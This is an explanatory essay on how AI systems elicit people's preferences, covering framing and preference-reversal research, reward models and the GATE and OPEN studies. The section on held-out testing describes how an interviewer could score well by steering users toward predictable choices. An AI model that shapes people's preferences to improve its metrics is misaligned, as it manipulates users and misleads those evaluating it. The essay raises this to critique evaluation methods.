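# Eliciting human preferences with AI: how systems help people find out what they want, and how they can change it

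## What preference elicitation is, and why people often cannot say what they want

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers, by asking, observing choices or both. Economists use it to put a value on clean air, doctors use it before surgery, and online shops use it to decide what to show first. An AI assistant needs it whenever a request leaves something open, as most requests do. But people often do not have an answer. For example, a shop's AI assistant might ask a woman buying her first pair of hiking boots how stiff a sole she wants. She has never walked in boots, so if she types "medium", the assistant will record an answer that does not reflect any preference she had before the question.

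Some of her other wishes are latent preferences, which she has not stated but would recognise as her own if somebody pointed them out. She is a vegetarian and will not buy leather, but she has not mentioned it because nobody asked. A single question would be enough to find this out. She also dislikes boots that close high around the ankle, but she could not have told the assistant so before it showed her a picture of a pair.

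The sole is different because she has no preference about it yet. Economists distinguish features that a buyer can inspect in the shop from those she can judge only through use, or hardly ever. She first has to learn that a stiff sole steadies a walker carrying a heavy pack over rocks but tires the foot on a flat path. Once she knows this, she may well come to prefer one sole to another. Psychologists call this preference construction, because the person forms the preference while being asked about it instead of retrieving it from memory. The assistant records "no leather", "low ankle" and "medium sole" in the same way, so the records don't show how she arrived at each one. For any system that elicits an answer, one therefore has to ask whether it discovered a preference, helped the person construct one, or pushed her towards one.

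### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what her choices imply she wants. Fischhoff and Manski (2000) write in *Elicitation of Preferences* that economists made preference central to their thinking about behaviour but mostly rejected elicitation and tried to infer preferences from choices instead. Economists had a good reason, because a woman buying hiking boots can say she will hike every weekend without having to do it. But her purchase is hard to interpret too. She may have bought the boots because they were the cheapest, the first on the page, or the only pair in her size. If she had no view about soles, her purchase cannot reveal a preference about them.

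Inferring a preference from either kind of evidence requires a theory of what lies behind it. Utility theory, the standard economic model, assumes that a person can compare any two options (her preferences are complete) and that her comparisons never run in a circle (they are transitive), so she can rank the options and choose the highest. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, adds invariance, the assumption that matters most here. The ranking should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on the method of asking (procedure invariance). Psychologists have tested both kinds of invariance and found that neither holds.

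### How the question changes the answer

The best-known failure of description invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Programme C has the same outcome as programme A, but only 22 percent chose it.

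Each person answered only one version, so these figures do not show anyone changing their mind. Still, a gap of 50 points between similar groups is hard to explain unless the wording determined the choice for a large share of them. One could object that the versions are not quite equivalent, since the first leaves the reader to work out that the other 400 people die. But Tversky and Kahneman report the same pattern among university faculty and physicians, who could presumably work that out.

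By contrast, another experiment in the same paper found a firm preference that a clearer display was enough to bring out. It asked 150 people to make two decisions together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most of them (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which add up to a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760. Only 3 percent took the risky gain and the sure loss, which add up to a 25 percent chance to win $250 and a 75 percent chance to lose $750, and so are better on both counts. When 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. People do prefer more money to less, but the first display made it hard to see that this preference applied.

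Procedure invariance fails when a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other, which psychologists call preference reversal. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested for this because the researchers' earlier work suggested that people attend mainly to the odds when they choose between gambles and mainly to the money when they price them. The researchers built pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the "P bet" (P for probability) gave a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1, and the "$ bet" gave a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates, playing for imaginary stakes, picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they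 would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 percent) asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. They had rated their preference for the chosen P bet just as strongly when they went on to reverse it as when they did not, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

People can be careless with imaginary money, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved the game to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it and volunteers played with their own money. A chip was worth 5 cents in most games and never more than 25, though one player lost $82.75. When the bets favoured the player, people chose the P bet 229 times out of 484, and in 185 of those 229 cases (81 percent) they then put a higher price on the $ bet. The opposite reversal occurred in 10 percent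 of the cases where they had chosen the $ bet. Predictions of each player's choices based on that player's prices would have been right 274 times out of 484, or 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The explanation that Lichtenstein and Slovic offered is that a person who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds, but not far enough. Choosing has no such starting point. There is a rival explanation, which is that people's preferences run in circles, and a little notation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Write H for the high-probability bet, L for the bet with the large prize, and C(H) and C(L) for the prices a person puts on them. A reversal means that she prefers H to L while C(L) is greater than C(H). If her prices are true measures of worth, then:

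C(H) is as good as H, which is better than L, which is as good as C(L), which is better than C(H).

So C(H) is better than itself, which means that either her preferences are circular or pricing and choosing do not measure the same thing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested these two explanations in 1990 by adding a fixed sum of cash, between the two prices, and having people choose between the cash and each bet. Slovic reports that 10 percent of the reversals were circular and the other 90 percent were failures of procedure invariance, mainly because people overpriced the bet with the large prize. They named a price for it and then preferred a smaller sum of cash to the bet. A related study replaced cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. That fits the idea that asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar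 amounts in the options.

Economists challenged this finding. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists, controlled for them, and still found the reversals. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the reversals would disappear whether the markets uncovered what people had wanted all along or merely taught them to give answers that match.

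Lichtenstein and Slovic kept the transcript of an interview in which Lichtenstein pressed a student about his own preference reversal. He had chosen the safer bet three times, yet priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. She walked him through a "money pump". She sells him the riskier bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for 401, which leaves her 149 points ahead and able to repeat the cycle. He saw the problem immediately and considered cutting his price for the riskier bet to 399, "just to make myself look rational". He then admitted that he would not really be willing to sell at that price, and that he would not be happier playing the riskier bet either. She stopped there because, she told him, the only thing left was to insult him. With a little more pushing he might well have given consistent answers, but she would have learned nothing more about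 what he wanted.

### Discovering, constructing and shaping

Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar (jobs, homes, surgical treatments), people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a master list. They may, for instance, lean on whichever feature seems most important. His claim is limited to such decisions, so people can still have settled preferences, like the woman who will not buy leather. According to Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people work out specific preferences from more basic values rather than making them up from nothing. They also look for cues around them, which may be helpful, manipulative or neither. The boot buyer wants to be comfortable and not to fall, but she has to work out what that implies about soles, and the assistant is one of her cues.

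If asking people what they want helps to form their answer, whoever asks is partly responsible for that answer. Environmental economists, who had long asked people what they would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands, ran into this problem early. In one experiment that Slovic reviews, people chose between better air quality and a computer upgrade and also put a price on each. Of these people, 41 percent chose the better air quality but put the higher price on the computer upgrade. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that designers of such surveys should work less like archaeologists, who uncover a value, and more like architects, who help to build a defensible one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised the same difficulty about informed consent in medicine. A doctor who lays out the options helps to construct the patient's preference,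 and MacLean thought the doctor should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rule for how to do so.

A system discovers a preference if the person already had it before being asked. The best evidence for this is that her answer stays the same when the method of asking changes. For example, a shopper might refuse leather when an assistant asks her outright, when she picks from photographs, and when she names prices. A preference is constructed if the person had no settled preference beforehand and different methods could have led to different ones. A system shapes a preference when it changes what the person wants, or what she says she wants.

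Construction and shaping overlap, since an assistant that explains soles to the woman changes what she says she wants. Whether the assistant helped or pushed her depends on what determined the direction of the change. If her own values and accurate facts determined it, another competent assistant that explained the same facts in a different order should leave her wanting roughly the same boots. If she would have ended up with different boots, the first assistant's choice of cues largely determined the change. Making this comparison takes more effort than recording her answer.

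### How AI systems usually learn preferences

The simplest source is a written prompt, which is a stated preference. A system that acts on one assumes that the user knows which details matter and can put them into words. Where the prompt leaves a gap, the system either guesses or asks a clarifying question about it. Labelled examples require less vocabulary. The woman marks twenty boots "yes" or "no", and the system fits a rule to her marks. This works well for the high ankle, which she recognises on sight, but it assumes that she judges the twentieth boot by the same standard as the first, although she may have learned something from the nineteen before it.

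With pairwise comparisons she only has to say which of two options is better. Developers of language models collect large numbers of such judgements about pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, a model that scores outputs or actions by how much it predicts a person will approve of them. They then train the AI system itself to produce outputs that score highly. A common way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output A a score r(A), and the probability that a person picks A over B is

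P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either option. If A scores one point higher, the person picks A about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores three points higher, about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The basic formula allows for noise, but it has no term for the wording of the question, the order of the comparisons, or what the person learned between comparisons. Because each score is a single number, the scores cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so the formula treats them as noise. A reversal like the one in Las Vegas would not appear at all, because the developer collected only choices and never asked for a price. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to this whole approach,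 which treats preferences as fixed targets for an AI to infer and optimise.

### What held-out choices can and cannot test

A developer who wants to know whether a system has learned a user's preferences usually checks its predictions. After the interview, the woman chooses between, say, ten pairs of boots. The developer withholds these choices from the system and counts how many it predicts correctly. This is a sensible test, and it will catch a system that misinterpreted her answers or relied on an incidental detail of the conversation.

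Preference elicitation systems are usually tested on how well they predict a person's later choices, but the interview can change those choices. In an invented example, first-time buyers who aren't interviewed would split evenly between waterproof boots and lighter, airier ones. One assistant asks balanced questions, leaves the split unchanged, and predicts 70 percent of the later choices. Another asks everybody about wet socks and blisters, and afterwards 90 percent of buyers pick the waterproof pair. The second assistant can score 90 percent by predicting "waterproof" for every customer, so the usual test would rank it as the better interviewer even if it had learned nothing about any of them.

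The framing experiment shows the same weakness with real figures. A system that concluded from the first group's answers that people favour the certain option would be right for about 72 percent of new people who read about lives saved, but for only about 22 percent of those who read about deaths. A developer who used the lives-saved wording in both the interview and the test would see only the 72 percent figure. This can happen without anyone intending it. Training a system to raise its score on held-out choices rewards anything that raises the score, including questions that make people more predictable. How far real systems drift in this direction is an empirical question.

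An obvious fix is to also collect some choices before the interview. This can show that the woman's preferences changed, but not what kind of change it was. If she picked soles at random beforehand and picks them firmly once she understands them, the interview probably helped her. Some of the change may also have nothing to do with the system, since Simon and colleagues (2008) note that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding. Even making the early choices may affect her preferences. Kanwal and Tran point out in their review of the psychology that making a choice can shift later preferences, most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as a first-time buyer's is likely to be.

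A more informative test is to give similar users different interviews and see whether they end up wanting different things. If each assistant predicts its own users' choices well, but the two groups choose opposite kinds of boots, then much of that accuracy comes from the assistants' influence on what users want. Researchers can also look for reflective endorsement, meaning that the woman approves of her preference after considering it and how it arose. They can tell her which questions the assistant asked and why, then see whether she still wants the boots, although the wording of this explanation could also influence her answer.

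## Letting a language model ask the questions: the GATE experiments

Someone who tells a news app that she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional tour, or she may want to improve her own serve. She could clear this up in one sentence, but only if she noticed that what she said was ambiguous. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed giving that job to a language model, which questions the user and then uses her answers to predict her choices. They called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) changed some of the paper's claims in a revised version, published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

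### How GATE works

Li and colleagues classify elicitation methods by whether they are interactive or passive, and by whether the user labels examples or writes in free-form language. An interactive method adapts its next query to what the user has already said, while a passive one has the user supply everything at once. GATE is interactive and uses free-form language, a combination for which they found no existing methods.

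| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of examples | Active learning: the system picks the next example for the user to label |
| Free-form language | Prompting: the user writes a description | GATE: a language model asks, and the user answers in her own words |

A good method tells the system a lot about the user without costing her much effort. To express this as a formula, write f for the user's preferences, meaning a function that gives her verdict on any item. Write s for the specification, which is everything she typed or labelled, and f̂(s) for the predictor that the system builds from it. C(s) is the cost of the specification to her, for example the number of words she typed. A(f, f̂(s)) is the disagreement between her verdicts and the predictions, averaged over some set of items. The best method makes this sum as small as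 possible, on average across users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

The weights α and β set how much effort matters compared with wrong predictions. Li and colleagues gave everybody five minutes, compared how accurate the predictions were, and asked about effort separately, rather than optimising this sum directly.

The formula assumes that the user's preferences, f, are fixed before the first question. It therefore doesn't distinguish between an interview that lowers A by finding those preferences and one that lowers A by changing them to be easier to predict.

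GATE consists mostly of two prompts. The first gives the model a description of the task and the conversation so far, and tells it to generate the most informative question about something not yet covered, in plain language and without asking too much at once. The model does not calculate how informative a question would be. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) aims to fill that gap with a system called OPEN. The second prompt gives the model the finished transcript and a new item, and asks for the probability that the user would say yes to it.

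Li and colleagues tried three kinds of query:

- Generated examples. The model invents an item for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine. This is concrete, and it can present her with cases she had not thought of.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether she enjoys articles about health and wellness. These cover more ground than a single example and are still easy to answer.
- Open-ended questions, such as what her hobbies are and why they appeal to her. These can bring out the most, but they can also be vague or hard to answer.

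Users could answer any question at whatever length they liked. The researchers also tried free conversation in early experiments. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task, so the researchers restricted it to one type of question at a time.

### The study

The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their experiments and analyses in advance. They recruited 388 English speakers, mostly through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Each person used one method in one domain, so each group had between 19 and 31 people. After up to five minutes of questions, labelling or writing, participants judged test items that the system had not seen. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions.

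In the article domain, participants said whether they would like to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles, based on the source, the title and a short description. In the moral domain, they judged 28 scenarios in which somebody wants to steal a loaf of bread, for instance because they are hungry or because the bread was originally theirs. In the email domain, they decided whether each of 54 strings of text looked like a well-formed email address.

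The email task fits the word "preference" least well. Li and colleagues presented it in the preprint as gathering requirements for software, and in the ICLR version as finding out how much a person knows, for example before teaching her. An international standard defines which addresses are valid, and the participants gave their intuitions about it. Good predictions here show that an interview can reveal someone's beliefs, which is useful but less informative about what she wants.

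In every domain, one group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. The article domain had two more comparison groups because it was the only one with a large pool of real examples. One group labelled random articles from a Microsoft collection of 160,000, and the other labelled articles that the system drew in turn from 15 clusters to cover different subjects.

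### Measuring what the model learned

The main measure is p(correct), the probability the model assigns to the user's actual answer. Suppose GPT-4 has no information about two users and gives each a 0.5 probability of wanting to read an article about basketball. After the interviews, it raises the probability of "yes" to 0.8 for the first user, who answers yes, so her p(correct) rises by 0.3. It raises the probability of "yes" to 0.7 for the second user, but he answers no. His p(correct) is the probability of "no", so it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2. The mean gain is (0.3 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.05. A small average gain can therefore include a large improvement for one user and a large mistake for another.

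Li and colleagues also wanted to credit methods that learn quickly, so they plotted the mean gain after each minute and used the area under the curve as their main score. Over five minutes, a method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stays level scores 0.45, while one that climbs steadily to 0.10 scores 0.25.

They had first asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, but it tended to give the same answer for the whole test set. Using probabilities solved that problem, but p(correct) can give a higher average score to an extreme prediction than to a calibrated one. If a user says yes to 70 percent of one type of article, a calibrated prediction of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a prediction of 1 scores 0.70. Some of the gain after an interview could therefore come from GPT-4 becoming more confident without knowing more.

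A second measure, AUROC, partly checks this. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" item than to a randomly chosen "no" item, so it depends only on how the model ranks the items, not on how extreme its probabilities are. The general pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and the results varied much more. Li and colleagues think this is because GPT-4's probabilities were poorly calibrated from one question to the next. I expect boldness accounts for some of it too, but these figures cannot separate the two.

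### What the interviews achieved

All three kinds of query improved GPT-4's predictions in all three domains over its guesses before any interaction. The gains were statistically significant for articles and for the ethics of stealing bread. For email addresses, only the gain from generated examples was significant.

The comparison with user-written prompts is less clear. In the preprint, Li and colleagues counted improvements over prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the absolute score and in 7 of 10 on the area under the curve. Three kinds of query in three domains make nine settings, so it is hard to tell what the tenth was, and the ICLR version omits the count. The preprint also highlighted yes-or-no questions, which did better than prompts in every domain. The ICLR version instead highlights open-ended questions, which beat the alternatives for articles and email addresses and did as well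 as prompts in the moral domain. Both versions report the same number of participants in each group. Both claims can be true, but the change in which type is highlighted is a good reason not to put much weight on the ranking of the three.

No kind of query significantly outperformed prompts in the moral domain, where each group had about 30 people. In the other domains, GATE's lead was often no longer significant when the researchers compared only the final p(correct) after five minutes. They conclude that GATE improves quickly and then levels off. Its best-supported advantage is therefore speed, and a user with ten minutes to write a careful prompt might do just as well.

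Participants also rated mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding. Labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest.

People who wrote prompts overestimated how much they had covered. In the article domain, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test items and at 3.9 afterwards. In the moral domain, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. For email addresses, the prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than with no information, so prompts were an easy method to beat in that domain. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test.

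This participant had probably seen addresses ending in ".edu" before but did not think of them when writing a rule. If so, the view was latent, and one example was enough to bring it out. That may be why generated examples did well in this domain. It also shows why a system should not treat a rule as final just because the user wrote it down.

### Did the interviews change people's preferences?

Li and colleagues knew that their questions might affect the answers. They cite earlier work on auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it easier to predict. To check for this, they compared the shares of interviewed people and prompt writers who said yes to each test item. The two shares were close, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

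The plot is evidence against a large shift in one direction. If GPT-4 had talked most people into approving of theft, the interviewed group would have approved more often. But opposite changes cancel out in a group average. Suppose 15 of 30 people would say yes to an article without an interview. If five of them switch to no because of the interview and five of the others switch to yes, 15 still say yes, although a third of the group has changed their minds.

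This kind of cancelling is quite likely if people try to be consistent. A woman who has told a chatbot that she follows sport may pick a sports article to match, while a man who said sport bores him may skip the same article when he would otherwise have read it. The share of people who choose the article stays the same, but both people's choices become easier to predict, so GATE's score goes up. Participants could also look back at their conversations while they judged the test items. The researchers told them to go with their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said earlier, but could not verify that they did.

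Small changes would also be hard to see, because the article domain had only 30 prompt writers and 92 people who had answered GPT-4's queries. If everyone in both groups had a 50% probability of liking an article, the shares who liked it could easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance alone, and sometimes by 20. A small shift would stand out only if it were consistent across many items rather than one or two.

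The prompt writers had also spent up to five minutes thinking about their preferences. If writing a paragraph about stealing bread changes people's views as much as answering questions about it does, the two groups will match even though both have changed. A group that went straight to the test items would have been a better baseline.

This result is also in some tension with another. Participants reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, more so for ethics and email addresses than for articles. A new consideration should change at least a few judgements. Perhaps it did, and the test scenarios then raised the same considerations for the prompt writers, since the researchers had written the scenarios to cover a wide range of moral theories. If so, the interviews may have helped people form a view slightly earlier than they would have anyway.

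Testing this properly requires randomly assigning people to interviews or advice that favor different answers. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) did this with advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five.

### Results with other and newer models

The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model is several generations old. Li and colleagues also tested Mixtral, an openly available model, in the article domain, where it performed about as well as GPT-4 both at asking questions and at making predictions. But Mixtral tended to keep asking about whatever the user mentioned first. One user said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about it for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in an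 emergency.

Earlier in that conversation, Mixtral had asked about post-apocalyptic fiction as an inspiration for emergency shelters and food storage. The user had never looked into it but said it sounded interesting. If the user later chose an article about storing food, it would be very hard to tell whether Mixtral had discovered an interest or created one.

Starting with broad questions may help avoid this problem. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) includes a conversation about restaurants in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began with general questions and soon found that the user avoided spicy food. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, moved on to specific dishes after one turn and took longer to find this out. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the questioning model also asked about film genres and decades before special effects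 and humour.

Li and colleagues also had a later model, GPT-4o, make predictions from the GPT-4 transcripts. Open-ended questions still beat every alternative for articles but fell behind for email addresses. They attribute the weaker email result to noisy answers, citing a user who said that an address need not contain a period after the @ sign and then accepted "user@domain.edu". But these answers are consistent, because a period can be allowed without being required. GPT-4o predicted that the user would reject the address, so the error here seems to lie in the model's prediction rather than the user's answers.

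Two studies from 2026 used much newer models to test whether adapting the questions to the person helps. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned homeowners to talk about windows and doors either with an interviewer running on GPT-5.1 (139 people) or in response to fixed questions (154 people). People in the adaptive interviews spoke for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 for those given fixed questions, and the researchers identified 238 distinct customer needs in their answers, compared with 188.

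They then built a "digital twin" of each participant, a language model meant to answer as that person would, and tested it on the participant's own reactions to real advertisements and marketing claims. Accuracy on the ratings was 0.743 with the adaptive interviews and 0.742 with the fixed questions. Twins given only a person's demographics scored 0.731 and 0.726 in the same two groups. The interviews seem to have helped a little, but the richer, adaptive ones did not make the predictions any better than the fixed questions did.

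Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found even less. DeepSeek models interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten open questions about their lives and three to five adaptive follow-ups. GPT-5 then predicted how each person would answer 25 dilemmas. It was right 40.0 percent of the time with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7 percent of the time. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the adaptive follow-ups did no better than the fixed ones.

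To find out why, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the causes of 453 wrong predictions. In 85 percent of these cases, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. No human reviewed this analysis, though a second model mostly agreed with it. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out a person's general traits but not how she decides in a particular situation. Another possibility is that many participants had no settled view on these dilemmas until they faced them, which would have left little for an interview to find.

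Su and colleagues also cite GATE as bringing no significant gain in the moral domain. GATE did not improve significantly on written prompts there, but it did improve significantly on having no information. Its moral questions and test were all about stealing bread, whereas the one-hour interviews covered people's lives in general and the dilemmas covered many subjects. A short interview about the decision at hand may well be more useful than a long, general one.

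Neither of these studies repeats the GATE experiment, because GATE compared adaptive questions with a blank page and with labelled examples, but not with a fixed list of open questions. Its advantage over prompts may come from asking people anything at all, rather than from basing each question on the last answer. Deng and colleagues did improve a twin's predictions of ratings by giving it the person's reaction to one similar item, such as another commercial.

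## Choosing the most informative question: Bayesian elicitation with OPEN

GATE relies on GPT-4 to judge which question would be most informative. Language models write fluently, so a weak question is hard to spot. "Do you enjoy articles that go into technical detail?" sounds sensible, but people who read mainly about science may answer it much like people who read mainly about sport.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness with the game of 20 Questions, in which one language model questions another to identify a hidden answer, such as an animal. GPT-4o guessed 45 percent of the animals when simply prompted to ask informative questions, and 70 percent when prompted to pick the most informative question from a list of candidates. When a program calculated how informative each candidate was and picked the best, the figure rose to 93 percent, so GPT-4o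 was evidently better at writing good questions than at recognising them.

The researchers say this happens because the model puts most of its probability on a few guesses and keeps producing guesses that contradict earlier answers, more so as the game goes on. Uncorrected, these faults also affect the calculation. When the program used GPT-4o's raw guesses, without removing the contradictory ones, it identified only 25 percent of the animals, which is worse than plain prompting. These models are old, and newer ones may choose better.

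### What a question is worth

Suppose a system has two hypotheses about a reader, that she reads mainly for science or mainly for sport, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

With two equally likely hypotheses, H is 1 bit. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

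EIG(q) = H[θ] − E_y( H[θ | y, q] )

Here θ stands for the reader's preferences, q for the question and y for her answer. E_y is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

One possible question is whether she would rather read about a new telescope than about a cup final. Say that a science reader answers yes with probability 0.9 and a sport reader with probability 0.1. If she says yes, Bayes' rule gives

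P(science | yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits. A no also leaves 0.47 bits, with sport now at 0.9, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For the question about technical detail, say the probabilities of a yes are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Question | Yes, if science reader | Yes, if sport reader | P(science) after a yes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
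| Telescope or cup final? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Technical detail? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 bits |

The reader would have to answer yes to six separate questions like the one about technical detail before the probability of science passed 0.9. After a yes to the telescope question, another question just as sharp would provide only 0.21 bits, because less is left to find out. A system with other topics to cover would usually do better to ask about those next.

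The same quantity can also be written from the side of the answers:

EIG(q) = H[y | q] − E_θ( H[y | θ, q] )

This is the uncertainty about her answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew her preferences. For both questions above, yes and no are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. They differ only in the second term (0.47 against 0.97 bits). Choudhury and colleagues point out that several earlier methods assume that a person's preferences fully determine her answer. One of these is the method that *Active Preference Inference Using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, 2023) applied to online shopping. This assumption makes the second term zero, so the two questions look equally good. In *BED-LLM*'s film-preference experiment, choosing questions by the first term alone did no better than plain prompting.

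The formula doesn't account for how hard a question is to answer or whether people will answer it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) addresses the second problem by adjusting the gain for the probability of a response. The formula also assumes, as GATE's did, that the reader already has preferences, so if she picks the telescope on a whim, the probability of science still rises to 0.9.

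### One full cycle

Handa and colleagues designed OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language) so that GPT-4 handles the language and a small Bayesian model handles the uncertainty. In their article-recommendation task, it works as follows:

1. **List the features.** GPT-4 reads a description of the task and names ten topics that might affect what people choose, such as politics, sport, cooking and science, in order of likely interest.
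2. **Set the starting probabilities.** The Bayesian model assumes that the reader has a weight for each topic, positive if it attracts her and negative if it puts her off, and that an article's appeal is the sum of the weights of its topics. At the start, each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero. The curve is wider for topics that GPT-4 ranked higher, on the assumption that people differ more about them. The program then draws many sets of ten weights. Handa and colleagues call each set a "persona", because it describes one person the reader might turn out to be.
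3. **Choose the question.** Every question compares two imaginary articles with two topics each. Ten topics make 45 pairs, and so 990 different comparisons. The program estimates the expected information gain of the comparisons and takes the highest.
4. **Put it into words.** GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into a question and invents an example article for each side.
5. **Update.** The reader picks A or B, and the program gives more weight to the personas that made her pick likely. It then fits new bell curves to the reweighted personas, draws a fresh set and goes back to step 3.
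6. **Predict.** GPT-4 rates how strongly each topic features in a real article. The Bayesian model combines these ratings with the personas to predict which of two articles she would choose.

The update uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Say option A is about science and the arts, and option B is about sport and food. A persona with weights of 1.5, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 for these topics scores A at 2.0 and B at −0.2. The difference is 2.2, so this persona picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2)), or 0.90. A persona with the opposite tastes picks A with probability 0.10. If the reader picks A, the first persona counts nine times as much as the second in the next round.

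### What the user study found

Handa and colleagues recruited 255 English speakers in the United States through Prolific and split them into six groups. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs, which the researchers made from New York Times headlines and opening lines. The groups differed in where the questions came from and in what predicted people's choices.

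| Questions | Predictions | People |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | OPEN | 44 |
| GPT-4, pairwise | OPEN | 48 |
| OPEN, as raw lists of features | OPEN | 39 |
| OPEN | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4, pairwise | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4, open-ended | GPT-4 | 39 |

The score was the area under the curve of accuracy gains over the five minutes, similar to the GATE study's score. It was highest when OPEN both chose the questions and made the predictions. Using GPT-4 for either task lowered the score, which suggests that GPT-4 was worse both at choosing comparisons and at drawing conclusions from the answers. The score also fell when people had to interpret the raw features without GPT-4's wording. Their answers were much less useful, and one person reported being "thoroughly confused". With about 40 people in each group, the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

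When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions, which Li and colleagues had found best for articles, did far better than pairwise ones, including those that OPEN had selected. This makes sense, because a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, while a reader who writes "I follow cycling, I cook most evenings and I avoid politics" has covered three topics in one answer. But OPEN's update needs an A or a B, so its predictor cannot use that sentence. The study therefore never combined the best questions with the best predictor. OPEN won overall, but we don't know how well that combination would do.

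The participants' comments fit the idea that fluent questions can be poor ones. Some found GPT-4's open-ended questions repetitive, and one felt the chatbot ignored their input "as though it had its own 'agenda'". People who answered GPT-4's pairwise questions at first rated them as covering their preferences well, but lowered that rating sharply after seeing the test articles. OPEN's questions were no more demanding than the others.

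Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten topics by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. The researchers conclude that people's own rankings are not a good guide to their preferences. Part of the problem, however, is that a ranking does not show whether the reader loves her top topic or only slightly prefers it to the next one, or whether she dislikes the last. OPEN's own weights also predicted less well once the researchers reduced them to a ranking.

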